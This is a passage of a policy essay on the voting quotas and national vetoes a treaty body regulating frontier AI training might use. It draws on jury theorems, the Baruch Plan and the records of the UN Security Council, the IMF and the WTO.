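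### Members who rely on the same evaluation

The calculation assumes that members make their mistakes independently, but in practice they might all read the same safety evaluation, perhaps one based on data the company selected. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent and reasonably competent jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that when jurors share the same evidence, a larger jury only gets better at interpreting it. The chance of a correct verdict then approaches, but can't exceed, the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

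Suppose that 5% of unsafe systems pass the evaluation as though they were safe, and that members then vote yes with probability 0.8, as they would for a safe system. A simple majority would approve 8.6% of unsafe systems and a three-quarters majority 4.1%. The higher quota therefore only halves these approvals, whereas without this assumption it cut them by a factor of 23. Even that reduction comes from rejecting a fifth of all systems that look safe. If members adopted the evaluation's conclusion, all twelve would vote the same way, and 5% of unsafe systems would be approved under any quota.

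Dietrich and List also prove that even a unanimous jury verdict may not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If safe and unsafe systems are equally common in the example, a system that wins all twelve votes still has about a one in 21 chance of being unsafe. If a treaty required 99% confidence that a system is safe, raising the quota would not be enough to reach it.

In some circumstances a unanimous vote should count as a warning. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts that someone may have captured, for example by bribing or intimidating the judges. An honest panel and a captured one look most alike when the vote is unanimous, so some dissent can make a conviction more trustworthy. The paper describes the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, as acquitting a defendant when the judges voted unanimously to convict. A run of 12–0 votes on an AI board might be a good reason to check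 where the members get their information, though it would be strange for the board to reject a proposal because everyone supported it.

Independent evidence would probably do more to prevent errors than requiring a few extra votes. Members could commission separate evaluations, use different tests or send their own inspectors, as the United States and China would under MIRI's November draft. This is expensive, and most countries lack the expertise. If twelve members rely on only three separate evaluations, their votes may be closer to three independent judgments than to twelve.

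### Why a unanimity rule can let more unsafe systems through

The examples so far also assume that members vote according to their own findings. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that this can be a mistake for jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict, and that requiring unanimity, which is meant to protect innocent defendants, can lead juries to convict more of them. The same reasoning applies to a board that must approve a system unanimously. Suppose the harm ratio is 20, so members want to approve a system only if the odds that it is safe are better than 20 to 1. One member's investigation suggests that the system is unsafe.

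1. The member's vote makes a difference only if the other eleven vote yes. Otherwise the proposal fails anyway.
2. If the others vote according to their findings, eleven yes votes mean eleven favourable investigations. Even after counting the member's own unfavourable one, the odds that the system is safe are almost 14,000 to 1.
3. The member therefore does better to vote yes and ignore its own finding.
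4. Every other member can reason in the same way. As more of them vote yes despite unfavourable findings, a yes vote becomes weaker evidence of safety.
5. The process settles when a member with an unfavourable finding no longer has a reason to prefer either vote. In this example, such members vote yes 43% of the time.

If the board must be unanimous, it approves 0.23% of unsafe systems, compared with 0.17% under the three-quarters rule, and only 23.5% of safe systems, compared with 79.5%.

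Under the three-quarters rule, members have no reason to ignore their findings at this harm ratio. A member's vote is decisive only if eight of the others vote yes and three vote no. If its finding is unfavourable, the odds of safety are then only 17 to 1, so it should vote no. A veto holder is closer to a member under unanimity, because its refusal matters only if enough of the others have approved. With two vetoes and a quota of nine, a veto holder with an unfavourable finding would put the odds of safety at 63 to 1 and vote yes.

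*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found some evidence that real voters behave this way. The experimenters gave groups of three or six people a task resembling a jury's, sometimes with a discussion before the vote. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes fairly well but group decisions less accurately.

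*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts (1997)* disputes the conclusion. Under general conditions, jurors have good reason to vote honestly if they can talk before they vote or if a hung jury leads to a new trial. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Both features seem realistic for an international board, whose members would discuss a proposal first and could return to it after more tests. But discussion helps less if governments have conflicting interests. A government that wanted to delay a rival's project might exaggerate the dangers, and one that had found a flaw through espionage might keep quiet about it.

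The quota can also change what companies propose. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that earlier research on strategic voting had looked only at whether a group adopts a given proposal. A company that needs nine votes instead of seven might offer stricter security or accept more monitoring to win the last two. If so, a high quota would reject fewer safe systems than the table suggests and make some of the approved systems safer.

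### Why 75%?

Nothing in these arguments singles out three-quarters. Two well-known theorems support particular quotas, but neither supports this one.

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gives the classic argument for a simple majority. May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions a group might want. The rule should give a result for every possible set of votes, treat all members equally and treat both options equally, which is called neutrality. It should also be responsive, so that if the options are tied, one more supporter is enough for either to win.

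Of the conditions in May's theorem, a three-quarters rule fails only neutrality, which requires a voting rule to treat both options equally. If eight countries on a board of 12 want to allow larger training runs and four don't, the four prevail. This is probably a flaw when the board is choosing between two budgets, but when one option is irreversible, a high quota is meant to treat the options differently. National vetoes also fail the condition that all members count equally, which is harder to justify. May's theorem therefore shows why a treaty needs a reason to depart from one half, but not how far above it the quota should be.

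The second theorem concerns voting cycles. Suppose a board compares three packages of rules, and majorities prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Whichever package the board adopts, a majority would vote to replace it. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) proved that a quota of 64% eliminates such cycles if members' attitudes are similar enough. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) gave more general conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the votes against the average voter's favourite outcome.

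The 64% figure comes from geometry. In the simplest case, voters' favourite outcomes are spread evenly over a region without gaps or dents, with one dimension for each issue. For *n* issues, the required quota is 1 − (*n* / (*n* + 1))ⁿ. This is 50% for one issue and 55.6% for two, and it approaches 63.2% as issues are added, so 64% is enough for any number of issues.

The theorem may be of little use to an AI board. If the board is choosing only a compute threshold, a simple majority is enough to avoid cycles, as long as each member prefers thresholds closer to its favourite. Cycles are more likely if the board votes on packages that combine a threshold with inspections and conditions on internal deployment, but twelve governments split into rival blocs may not have the similar attitudes that the theorem requires. Crès and Ünver (2005) note that in the worst case, a stable outcome on *n*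 issues may need a quota as high as 1 − 1/*n*. That is 75% for four issues but 80% for five, so this result doesn't support three-quarters in general either.

Three-quarters is a convention, familiar from other organisations such as the WTO and easy to explain. It also means that one or two countries can't block a decision by themselves. These are sensible reasons to start negotiations there, but the right threshold depends on the board and the decision. In the binomial example, nine votes out of twelve is best for harm ratios between 17 and 159. If better evaluations reduced the chance that a member approves an unsafe system from 0.3 to 0.2, eight votes would be best for ratios between 16 and 256.

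## Why give some countries a veto, and which ones?

A high quota protects a country only if enough other members share its objection. On a board of 12 with a three-quarters rule, a government that opposes a larger training run needs three others to vote with it to block the run. The United States could probably find three among its allies, but China would have fewer to ask. Either might refuse to let its security depend on other countries' votes, and with a veto it wouldn't have to. Vetoes do little to prevent mistakes when all members are equally good judges, so the main reason to grant them is to get important countries to join and comply.

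### Countries that could build powerful AI alone

Suppose a government values the restraint that other countries would accept under the treaty at 10 units. It also sees a one-in-five chance that the board will later outvote it and impose a loss of 100, for example through a limit that closes its main laboratory while a rival's stays open. The expected loss is 20, so the government stays out. With a veto, the expected loss is zero, and the government joins. The other members give up the power to outvote it, but they would not have that power if it stayed out.

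The argument applies mainly to countries with a real alternative to joining, such as the United States and China, which could keep training frontier systems outside the treaty. Barbados would give up almost nothing by joining, because it could not train such systems anyway, and it would gain from other countries' restraint.

Even after joining, a powerful country may ignore a decision it voted against. Inspectors need its permission to enter its data centres, and the board has no police force. The other members could cut off trade or threaten force, but either would hurt them too. A decision that the country has accepted is much easier to carry out.

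A veto makes joining safer for a government, but it doesn't give that government a reason to want the treaty. In 2025 the United States spoke against global AI governance at the UN Security Council. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes this as a sharper break with earlier American policy than the US refusal to sign that year's Paris summit declaration. A government that objects to any international authority over AI would probably stay out even if it could block every decision.

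### Keeping one bloc from overtaking another

A majority could also use the body to get ahead. Suppose nine of the twelve members belong to one bloc. Each year they approve larger training runs for their own companies and reject similar requests from the other three as too risky. Every decision meets the quota, and some of the safety arguments may be sincere. But the three countries fall further behind, especially if the newest systems speed up AI research.

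If each bloc's leading country has a veto, it can block exemptions for the other's companies until its own companies get similar ones. Exemptions would then tend to go to both blocs or neither. This protects the balance between the rivals but not necessarily anyone's safety, since two governments that both want larger training runs can approve each other's.

The effect of a veto also depends on which decisions it covers. A veto over loosening a limit protects a country that is behind, because it can stop the leader from moving further ahead, while a veto over tightening lets the leader refuse a limit that would help others catch up. MIRI's November draft gives the council members both vetoes. A treaty could grant only the veto over loosening, but the leading country would then have less reason to join.

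### Which countries would qualify?

If a veto is meant to secure participation, a country should have one when the treaty would fail without that country. Negotiators could use several criteria, which select very different countries.

| Criterion | Countries it admits | Examples of countries it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of world AI compute | United States, China | Japan, India, every EU member |
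| Control of a step in making advanced chips | United States, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Taiwan | Russia, India and, on most definitions, China |
| Nuclear weapons | United States, Russia, China, Britain, France; also India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea if possession is enough | Japan, Germany, Netherlands |
| At least 5% of world population | India, China | United States, Russia, Brazil |
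| Exposure to harm | Potentially every country | None clearly |

Compute is the most direct measure of who could build dangerous AI outside the treaty. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that the United States controlled about 75% of global AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. A 10% cut-off would therefore give vetoes to the United States and China. A 5% cut-off would add the EU, which would have to agree internally on how to use its veto.

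These shares can change quickly. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries together. But they describe European plans for five "Gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. A treaty could recalculate the shares every few years, but a veto is less reassuring to a country that might lose it. Governments near the cut-off would also have a reason to build more data centres.

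If control of chip-making qualifies a country for a veto, the veto holders will include countries that train few frontier models but could help others escape the treaty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports. If the Netherlands stayed outside the treaty and its company ASML sold chip-making machines to anyone, treaty members would find it much harder to control who could train large models.

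Taiwan is a difficult case. Its company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would be unlikely to accept a treaty that gave Taiwan a veto. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders because of their role in the supply chain, but leaves out Taiwan to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan could still join later as an ordinary investor.

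The argument for giving nuclear powers a veto is that nobody can safely force them to comply. If only the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states qualified, the veto holders would be the same as on the UN Security Council. They would include Russia, which has little AI compute, but not the Netherlands, whose cooperation matters more for controlling chips. If every country with nuclear weapons qualified, North Korea would have a veto, and other governments might conclude that it had earned the veto by building a bomb.

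Giving vetoes on the basis of population or exposure to harm would be a way to pursue fairness. It might make the body more acceptable to the rest of the world, but most of the countries added could not build frontier AI on their own. A population cut-off of 5% would deny the United States a veto, because it has about 4% of the world's people, and the treaty would probably fail as a result. Exposure has no natural cut-off, since a small island state could lose its banking system to a single AI-enabled attack, while a large country could lose far more in total. If every exposed country had a veto, the board would need unanimity.

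The participation argument thus supports a veto for the United States and China, and perhaps some protection for the chip-making countries. It is weaker for India, Russia, Britain and France. Those four could instead have enough seats for several of them to form a blocking minority together, but not for any one of them to block a decision alone.

### Vetoes that come from weighted votes

A treaty can give a country a veto without naming the country. If a proposal needs a share *q* of the votes to pass, any member with more than 1 − *q* of the votes can block it alone. A member needs more than a third of the votes to do this under a two-thirds rule, and more than a quarter under a three-quarters rule. The United States has such a veto over major decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

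In MacAskill's design, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States has 52%, and the eight other founders have 15% between them. The other members have at most 48%, so they cannot pass a major decision without the United States. The United States cannot pass one alone either, because it is almost 15 percentage points short. All nine founders together have 67%, which is barely enough. If one of the other eight refused, the remaining founders would probably need votes from later investors or from the 10% share reserved for countries that comply with the rules.

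His main text also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, which creates another way to block a proposal. Six of the nine must say yes, so any four can defeat it. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them could do so with just 7.5% of the votes. Four of the eight, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, share intelligence with the United States, and the other four are chip-making countries. Either group could block a major decision if all its members voted no.

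China would have no veto. Even if it joined, bought all of the 23% open to later investors, and won every vote in the reserved 10%, the opposition would have 33%, and the founders' 67% would still exceed two-thirds. With a three-quarters quota, China could block a decision with its 23% and slightly more than two percentage points from the reserved share.

These calculations assume that the United States has 52% of the *votes*, but MacAskill bases votes on equity and lets companies buy equity without voting rights. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold the other 77%, and the American share of voting equity would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%. The United States could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and only the founders' count, which his appendix omits, would still limit its power. To avoid this, the treaty should fix the American share as a percentage of votes cast by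 countries, however much equity companies buy.

Weighting votes by compute would be even more one-sided. Based on the 2025 estimates, the United States could pass any decision by itself under a three-quarters rule. China, with 15% of the votes, could block a decision only if the quota were above 85%, and the EU, with 5%, only if it were above 95%. If negotiators used these weights and wanted to protect China, they would have to give it a veto by name.

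### The Baruch Plan

The best-known attempt to create a powerful technology regulator without a veto for the great powers dates from June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

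Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto the punishment of any country, including itself. In his speech *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) insisted, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave too little time for a long debate about what to do. He said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

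Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. It would have banned atomic weapons first and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Each country would have set its own legal penalties for violations, and the Security Council veto would have applied to all atomic matters. The United States would have had to disarm before it could be sure that others were not secretly arming.

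Gromyko objected to Baruch's voting rule in February 1947 (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He agreed that violators deserved punishment but argued that the Council had to punish them under the Charter, which required the five powers to agree. He argued that dropping that requirement would treat the great powers as likely violators from the start and spread suspicion among them. He accepted that the control body could decide some matters by majority in its daily work, including inspection. Warren Austin, the American delegate, replied that the remaining dispute was largely a legal one, about whether countries could set up enforcement under the Charter without relying only on the Security Council.

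Baruch and Gromyko each identified a real danger. A veto over punishment can make a treaty useless against the countries most able to break it, as Baruch feared, but removing the veto can let a stable majority use the treaty against its main opponent, as Gromyko feared. The Soviet Union had few allies among the voting countries. Kihss (1946) reported that the commission adopted its report, which included the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Ten out of twelve is 83%, more than a three-quarters rule would require. The vote made no difference because the plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto.

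According to the Los Angeles Times' *The new old arms control*, Gromyko held up the plan with procedural debates by arguing that suspending the veto would violate the UN Charter. The talks dragged on until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

The Baruch Plan failed for more reasons than its voting rule. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They also think the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, with or without a vote.

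They also point out that the plan contained a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources at the first stage, while the United States would have given up little until later and could have abandoned the process without losing much. An AI treaty that took effect in stages could have the same flaw. If China had to open its data centres to inspectors before the United States accepted any limit, an American promise not to use a veto would not reassure China much.

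Baruch's argument is strongest against a veto over enforcement. Suppose inspectors discover a secret training run in a country with a veto over every decision. That country can stop the board from declaring a violation or imposing a penalty. If its veto covers only new permissions, it can block other countries' requests but not a finding or penalty against itself. An AI treaty could therefore allow vetoes over permissions but not over enforcement, although a government with Gromyko's fears would most want protection from punishment.

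### Would China accept a body that could outvote it?

In May 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Lehane compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already includes China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) added that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would welcome global guidelines that included China.

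MacAskill encourages China to join but doesn't make it a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse. China would have to accept a permanent minority position in return for a share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips. Countries that neither joined nor followed the rules would lose all AI-related trade. This would be a strong incentive if China were far behind and expected to stay there.

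Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for a "Baruch Plan for AI", thinks Xi Jinping probably wouldn't agree to a treaty led by others, and Donald Trump surely wouldn't. Guerreschi wants the two presidents to lead the negotiations together, and notes that Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance. His prediction is a campaigner's judgment, and support for global governance in general is weak evidence of which voting rules a government would accept.

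A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China deal argued that any decision procedure that suited one of the two countries would tend to be unacceptable to the other, and that neither would want to give third countries the deciding vote. The critic also doubted that China saw itself as losing, since it leads in electricity, batteries and robots and might catch up in AI. A co-author of the plan replied that the country that is behind usually has more reason to want a deal. He conceded that China would have much less reason to want one if it caught up, or if it didn't realise how much a gap of a few months could matter, though the United States might then become keener on a deal.

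China belongs to the IAEA, whose board decides by majority and gives no country a veto, so it will sometimes join a body without having one. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, so the agency's inspections don't threaten its arsenal. A board that could limit China's largest training runs would affect its security much more directly. The Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan in 1946 is probably the closer precedent, because the Soviet Union was behind the United States in nuclear weapons, as China is in AI, and was working to catch up.

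Likewise, the United States has most of the world's AI compute and would be unlikely to accept a rule that let other countries outvote it on how to use that compute.

### Selling consent

A government with a veto can demand something in return for not using it, as any member can under unanimity. Suppose the board wants to exempt a medical project that would harm nobody. Even with no objection to the exemption, China might ask for looser export controls on chips before agreeing, or the United States might ask for a trade concession. If five veto holders each demanded 30% of the project's benefits, their demands would total 150%, and the exemption would fail.

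In a note for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that other countries could bargain with the United States for shared control of AI by threatening to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI or stop their citizens from working on American AI projects. Countries that used such threats to get the treaty signed would probably keep bargaining once it was in force.

Selling a veto is more dangerous when the holder's objection was justified. Suppose the United States, on a board of 12, wants permission for a larger training run worth 50 units to it. The run carries an expected loss of 30 for China and 20 for each of the other ten members. If only the United States and China had to agree, the United States could offer China trade concessions worth 40. Each would gain 10, and the other ten members would lose a total of 200.

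Under a three-quarters quota, the United States needs eight other votes. If no government accepts less than its loss, the cheapest eight cost at least 160. The run isn't worth that much, so the proposal fails even if China has no veto.

A veto is useful when one country would suffer far more harm than the others. Suppose the ten other members would lose only 3 each, while China would still lose 30. Without a veto, the United States could buy eight votes for 24 and outvote China, even though the total loss of 60 exceeds the gain of 50. If China had a veto, the United States would have to pay China 30 and seven others 21. That total of 51 is more than the gain, so it would give up. In these examples, the veto adds protection for a country that loses a lot, since the quota already protects members that each lose a little.

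Real governments don't calculate losses this neatly, and some would sell a vote for less than the harm to their citizens. Limiting the veto to a few major decisions would give its holder fewer opportunities to sell. A treaty could also require the holder to publish a safety reason for each refusal, which might make the crudest bargains embarrassing. This would probably help less, because a competent ministry can always find one.

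### Countries that are willing to leave

A veto restrains a powerful member only if that member would rather give up a training run than leave the treaty. If China vetoes an American run, the United States can withdraw and carry it out anyway.

Being able to leave also gives powerful countries something like a veto, even if the treaty doesn't mention one. Suppose leaving would make the United States 40 units worse off. Without a formal veto, the board could impose decisions that make it up to 40 units worse off, but would have to avoid anything worse because the United States might leave. A formal veto would let the United States block the less harmful decisions too. The two rules may lead to the same result on the most important questions, but a country with a formal veto can block far more of the board's ordinary work.

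The other members can make leaving less attractive. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. Because few companies make the essential machines and components, a country that left might struggle to replace its suppliers. The agreement would work less well against a country that could make its own chips, or if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for frontier training.

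Stopping exports doesn't affect chips a country already has. A government planning to leave could stockpile them first, and the United States starts with most of the world's supply. Under MacAskill's plan, an American government that left would lose the half of the project's computing power in other founding countries, but it would keep the half on its own territory unless another founder had used the kill switch in time.

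## How have such rules worked in existing organisations?

Governments have used supermajority votes and national vetoes for decades in organisations that deal with war, money, trade and seabed mining. None of these organisations regulates anything like AI training, but their records show how often members block decisions and how other members respond.

| Organisation | Rule for important decisions | Who can block a proposal |
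|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | Any permanent member, or any seven members |
| International Monetary Fund | 85% of weighted votes to change members' subscriptions | The United States alone, or others with more than 15% together |
| World Trade Organization | Three-quarters of members for waivers and interpretations; in practice, consensus | On paper, more than a quarter of members; in practice, any member |
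| International Seabed Authority (Council) | Two-thirds of votes, and no group of states with a majority against | More than a third of the votes, or a majority within one group |
| EU, most laws | 55% of member states with 65% of the population | 13 states, or four with more than 35% of the population |
| EU, foreign policy | Unanimity | Any member state |

### The Security Council

The Security Council's veto rule was a response to the League of Nations, whose Council let every member block action. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the League's rule led to gridlock, and the League also faltered without the United States. In 1945 the UN's founders gave vetoes only to the great powers, which encouraged them to join and stopped other countries from blocking decisions by themselves. The veto has worked well for securing the great powers' participation, since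 all five permanent members still belong to the UN.

The effect of the Security Council veto on decisions has varied widely. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025. The first row of this table is that total minus the organisation's figures for later periods.

| Period | Vetoes cast | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 233 | 5.3 |
| 1990–2014 | 36 | 1.4 |
| 2015–2024 | 47 | 4.7 |
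| 2025 | 4 | 4 |

The permanent members of the UN Security Council kept the same veto, but their use of it fell by almost three-quarters after the Cold War and later more than tripled. Relations between the powers must explain most of that change. These figures count two vetoes when Russia and China both veto a draft.

In the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union and Russia had cast 156 vetoes by 7 April 2026, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18 (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present*, 2026). Britain and France have not cast one since 1989. Vetoes are also concentrated in a few disputes. The 59 draft resolutions on peace and security defeated by veto since 2000 relate to just 18 situations, and almost a third of them concern the war in Syria (Sievers and Daws, 2026).

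UN sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme returned in September 2025, along with a panel of experts to monitor how countries applied them. A year later, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven Security Council members had voted in favour and two had abstained, according to Lederer's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel's mandate was due to run out on 26 September, Anadolu Agency reported in *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). An AI treaty could lose its inspectors in the same way if they needed a new mandate every year. Its compute threshold would still apply, but nobody would have the authority to check data centres.

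Russia argued that the Council had no legal basis for discussing the matter, because the resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal had expired. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that China, at a later debate in the General Assembly, blamed the United States for leaving that deal and attacking Iran during negotiations. Neither argument addressed whether the experts' work was useful. A government on an AI board could likewise veto inspections over an unrelated dispute.

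Permanent members sometimes let through resolutions they dislike. In November 2025 the Council adopted Resolution 2803, which supported a plan to end the war in Gaza and authorised an international force there. The vote was 13 to none, with Russia and China abstaining, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Israel & the Middle East 2000-Present*. Both also abstained in March 2026, when the Council condemned Iranian attacks on Gulf states. Less than four weeks later they vetoed a draft on security in the Strait of Hormuz that had eleven votes in favour, as UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reported.

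The drafts on Iran and Hormuz could still have failed if the veto had been abolished and the quota raised to three-quarters. A three-quarters majority of a 15-member council requires twelve votes, and each draft received eleven. They would have passed only if the rule ignored abstentions, because eleven of the thirteen votes for or against is about 85%.

A veto can also be one step in a negotiation. According to the list of vetoes in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, the United States, Britain and France blocked three drafts on South Africa on 31 October 1977. Four days later the Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo. The case was not typical, because the Council authorised only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War, but a count of vetoes alone would suggest that the Council had done nothing.

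On 30 October 2026 two rival UN Security Council drafts on Western Sahara failed, one because of a veto and the other for lack of votes. Russia vetoed the American draft, which supported Moroccan sovereignty over the territory and would have ended the UN's peacekeeping mission there the following April. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then won only three votes, with eleven abstentions. The United States voted against it, but the UK government (2015) does not count such votes as vetoes, because the draft would have failed anyway. Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the mission's mandate was due to expire the next day, sooner than either draft had proposed.

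Veto counts leave out drafts that governments never put to a vote because they expected to lose. The number of resolutions the Security Council adopts gives a rough idea of this hidden deadlock. It adopted 44 in 2025, the fewest since 1991 and down from 57 in 2021, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Some of the decline may have other causes, such as fewer peacekeeping missions to renew.

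Baruch's warning about vetoes over enforcement has proved correct in the UN Security Council. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member.

### The International Monetary Fund

Votes at the IMF depend mainly on each member's financial subscription, or "quota", which reflects the size of its economy. Changing these subscriptions requires 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.49%, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, and is the only country that can block a change by itself.

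In December 2010 IMF members agreed to double the fund's subscriptions, give emerging economies a larger share of them and elect the whole Executive Board. The IMF's *Historic Reforms Double Quota Resources* (2016) explains that the package was meant to make its decisions more legitimate as well as increase its resources. The members expected the reform to take effect in 2012. The Obama administration supported it, but the US Congress would not approve it.

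The IMF's quota and governance reforms included a treaty amendment that needed acceptance by members with 85% of the votes. The United States held almost 17% at the time, so the other members, with about 83%, could not pass the amendment without US acceptance. Congress approved the reforms in December 2015 (AFP, 2015). The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016), more than five years after the members had agreed to it.

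The IMF also postponed its next review of subscriptions while it waited for members to accept the amendment, and then missed a January 2015 deadline for completing that review, according to its *Press Release No. 15/20*.

Another increase has run into the same obstacle. In December 2023 members with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% rise in subscriptions, according to the IMF (2023). The United States must have been among them, since the total could not have been reached without it. But the IMF (2025) explains that the increase takes effect only when members with 85% of subscriptions have also consented in writing. The American share is 17.42%, so the increase cannot take effect without American consent. Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026) reported in April that the IMF's managing director was still hoping for approval from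 Congress that year. The IMF has since moved the deadline to November.

A country's legislature may end up holding its veto. If an AI treaty required national ratification for every change to the compute threshold, an American president could negotiate a lower limit, vote for it on the board and still be unable to bring it into force. The treaty could avoid this by making the board's vote final, although Congress might then be less willing to approve the treaty.

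The IMF continued to lend to Greece, Portugal and other countries in crisis during the five-year delay, and members provided temporary loans to increase its resources. Its board can approve loans by a simple majority of the weighted votes, and it usually reaches agreement without a formal vote. This is good evidence for reserving the highest voting threshold for a short list of decisions, as MacAskill does in his design for an AI project.

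### The World Trade Organization

The WTO's founding agreement allows three-quarters of its members to waive a member's obligation or adopt a binding interpretation of the rules. With 166 members, as in 2025, that means 125 votes. But members hardly ever vote. The agreement requires them to keep deciding by consensus, as they had under the earlier trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and to vote only if consensus fails. In November 1995 they agreed to seek consensus on waivers and new members before holding any vote.

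Consensus at the WTO means that no member present at the meeting formally objects, so absent and silent members count as consenting. Decisions that nobody minds are therefore easier to pass by consensus than by a three-quarters vote, because under the three-quarters rule an absent delegation has the same effect as a vote against, and some small members have no permanent office in Geneva.

Consensus is much harder to reach on controversial decisions, which is why the largest traders have preferred it. In a vote, many smaller economies could outvote the United States or the EU, and one successful vote would set a precedent for others. Smaller members also have reason to be cautious about voting, because a vote would not force a large economy to open its market, and trade without its cooperation may be worth little.

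The WTO is not unusual in having a voting rule that it seldom uses. Payton (2010) observes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules in their charters, but many often decide by consensus instead. Gould (2016) suggests that democratic governments value consensus because it lets them bargain out of public view. On an AI board, a three-quarters rule might similarly become a rule that everyone must agree, especially if members thought the United States or China would ignore a decision it had opposed.

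Any member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can block appointments to its Appellate Body, because members must appoint the judges by consensus. This court of up to seven judges heard appeals in trade disputes, with three judges on each case. The United States complained that the court was creating obligations that members had never accepted and was missing its deadlines. The United States blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and all new appointments from 2017.

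The remaining judges' terms then ran out one by one. In December 2019 the number of judges fell from three to one, so the court could no longer hear new appeals. By early 2025 the United States had refused more than 80 times to start filling the vacancies, although 130 members, or 78% of the membership, supported a proposal to do so. That share would have met a three-quarters quota.

The collapse of the WTO's appeals court also weakened the rest of the dispute system. Normally WTO members adopt a ruling unless all of them object, a rule known as reverse consensus, but they can't adopt one while an appeal is pending. A government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing to a court that has no judges. The EU, China and some other members have created their own arbitration system for appeals, but it binds only those that join.

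Some trade lawyers have argued that members could fill the vacancies by majority vote if consensus failed. Members have not tried this, perhaps because the legal basis is disputed and an outvoted United States might leave. The United States was able to disable the court by blocking appointments and waiting, without changing the rules or winning any votes. An AI treaty that required consensus to appoint inspectors or a Director-General would give every member the same opportunity.

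In the 1990s, when some GATT members resisted new commitments, the largest traders got around the consensus rule by withdrawing from the old treaty and joining a new one that created the WTO. The other members had to accept the commitments or lose their trade benefits, according to Forethought. This worked because the holdouts needed access to the large markets, so it would be much less effective against a holdout such as the United States or China.

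### The International Seabed Authority

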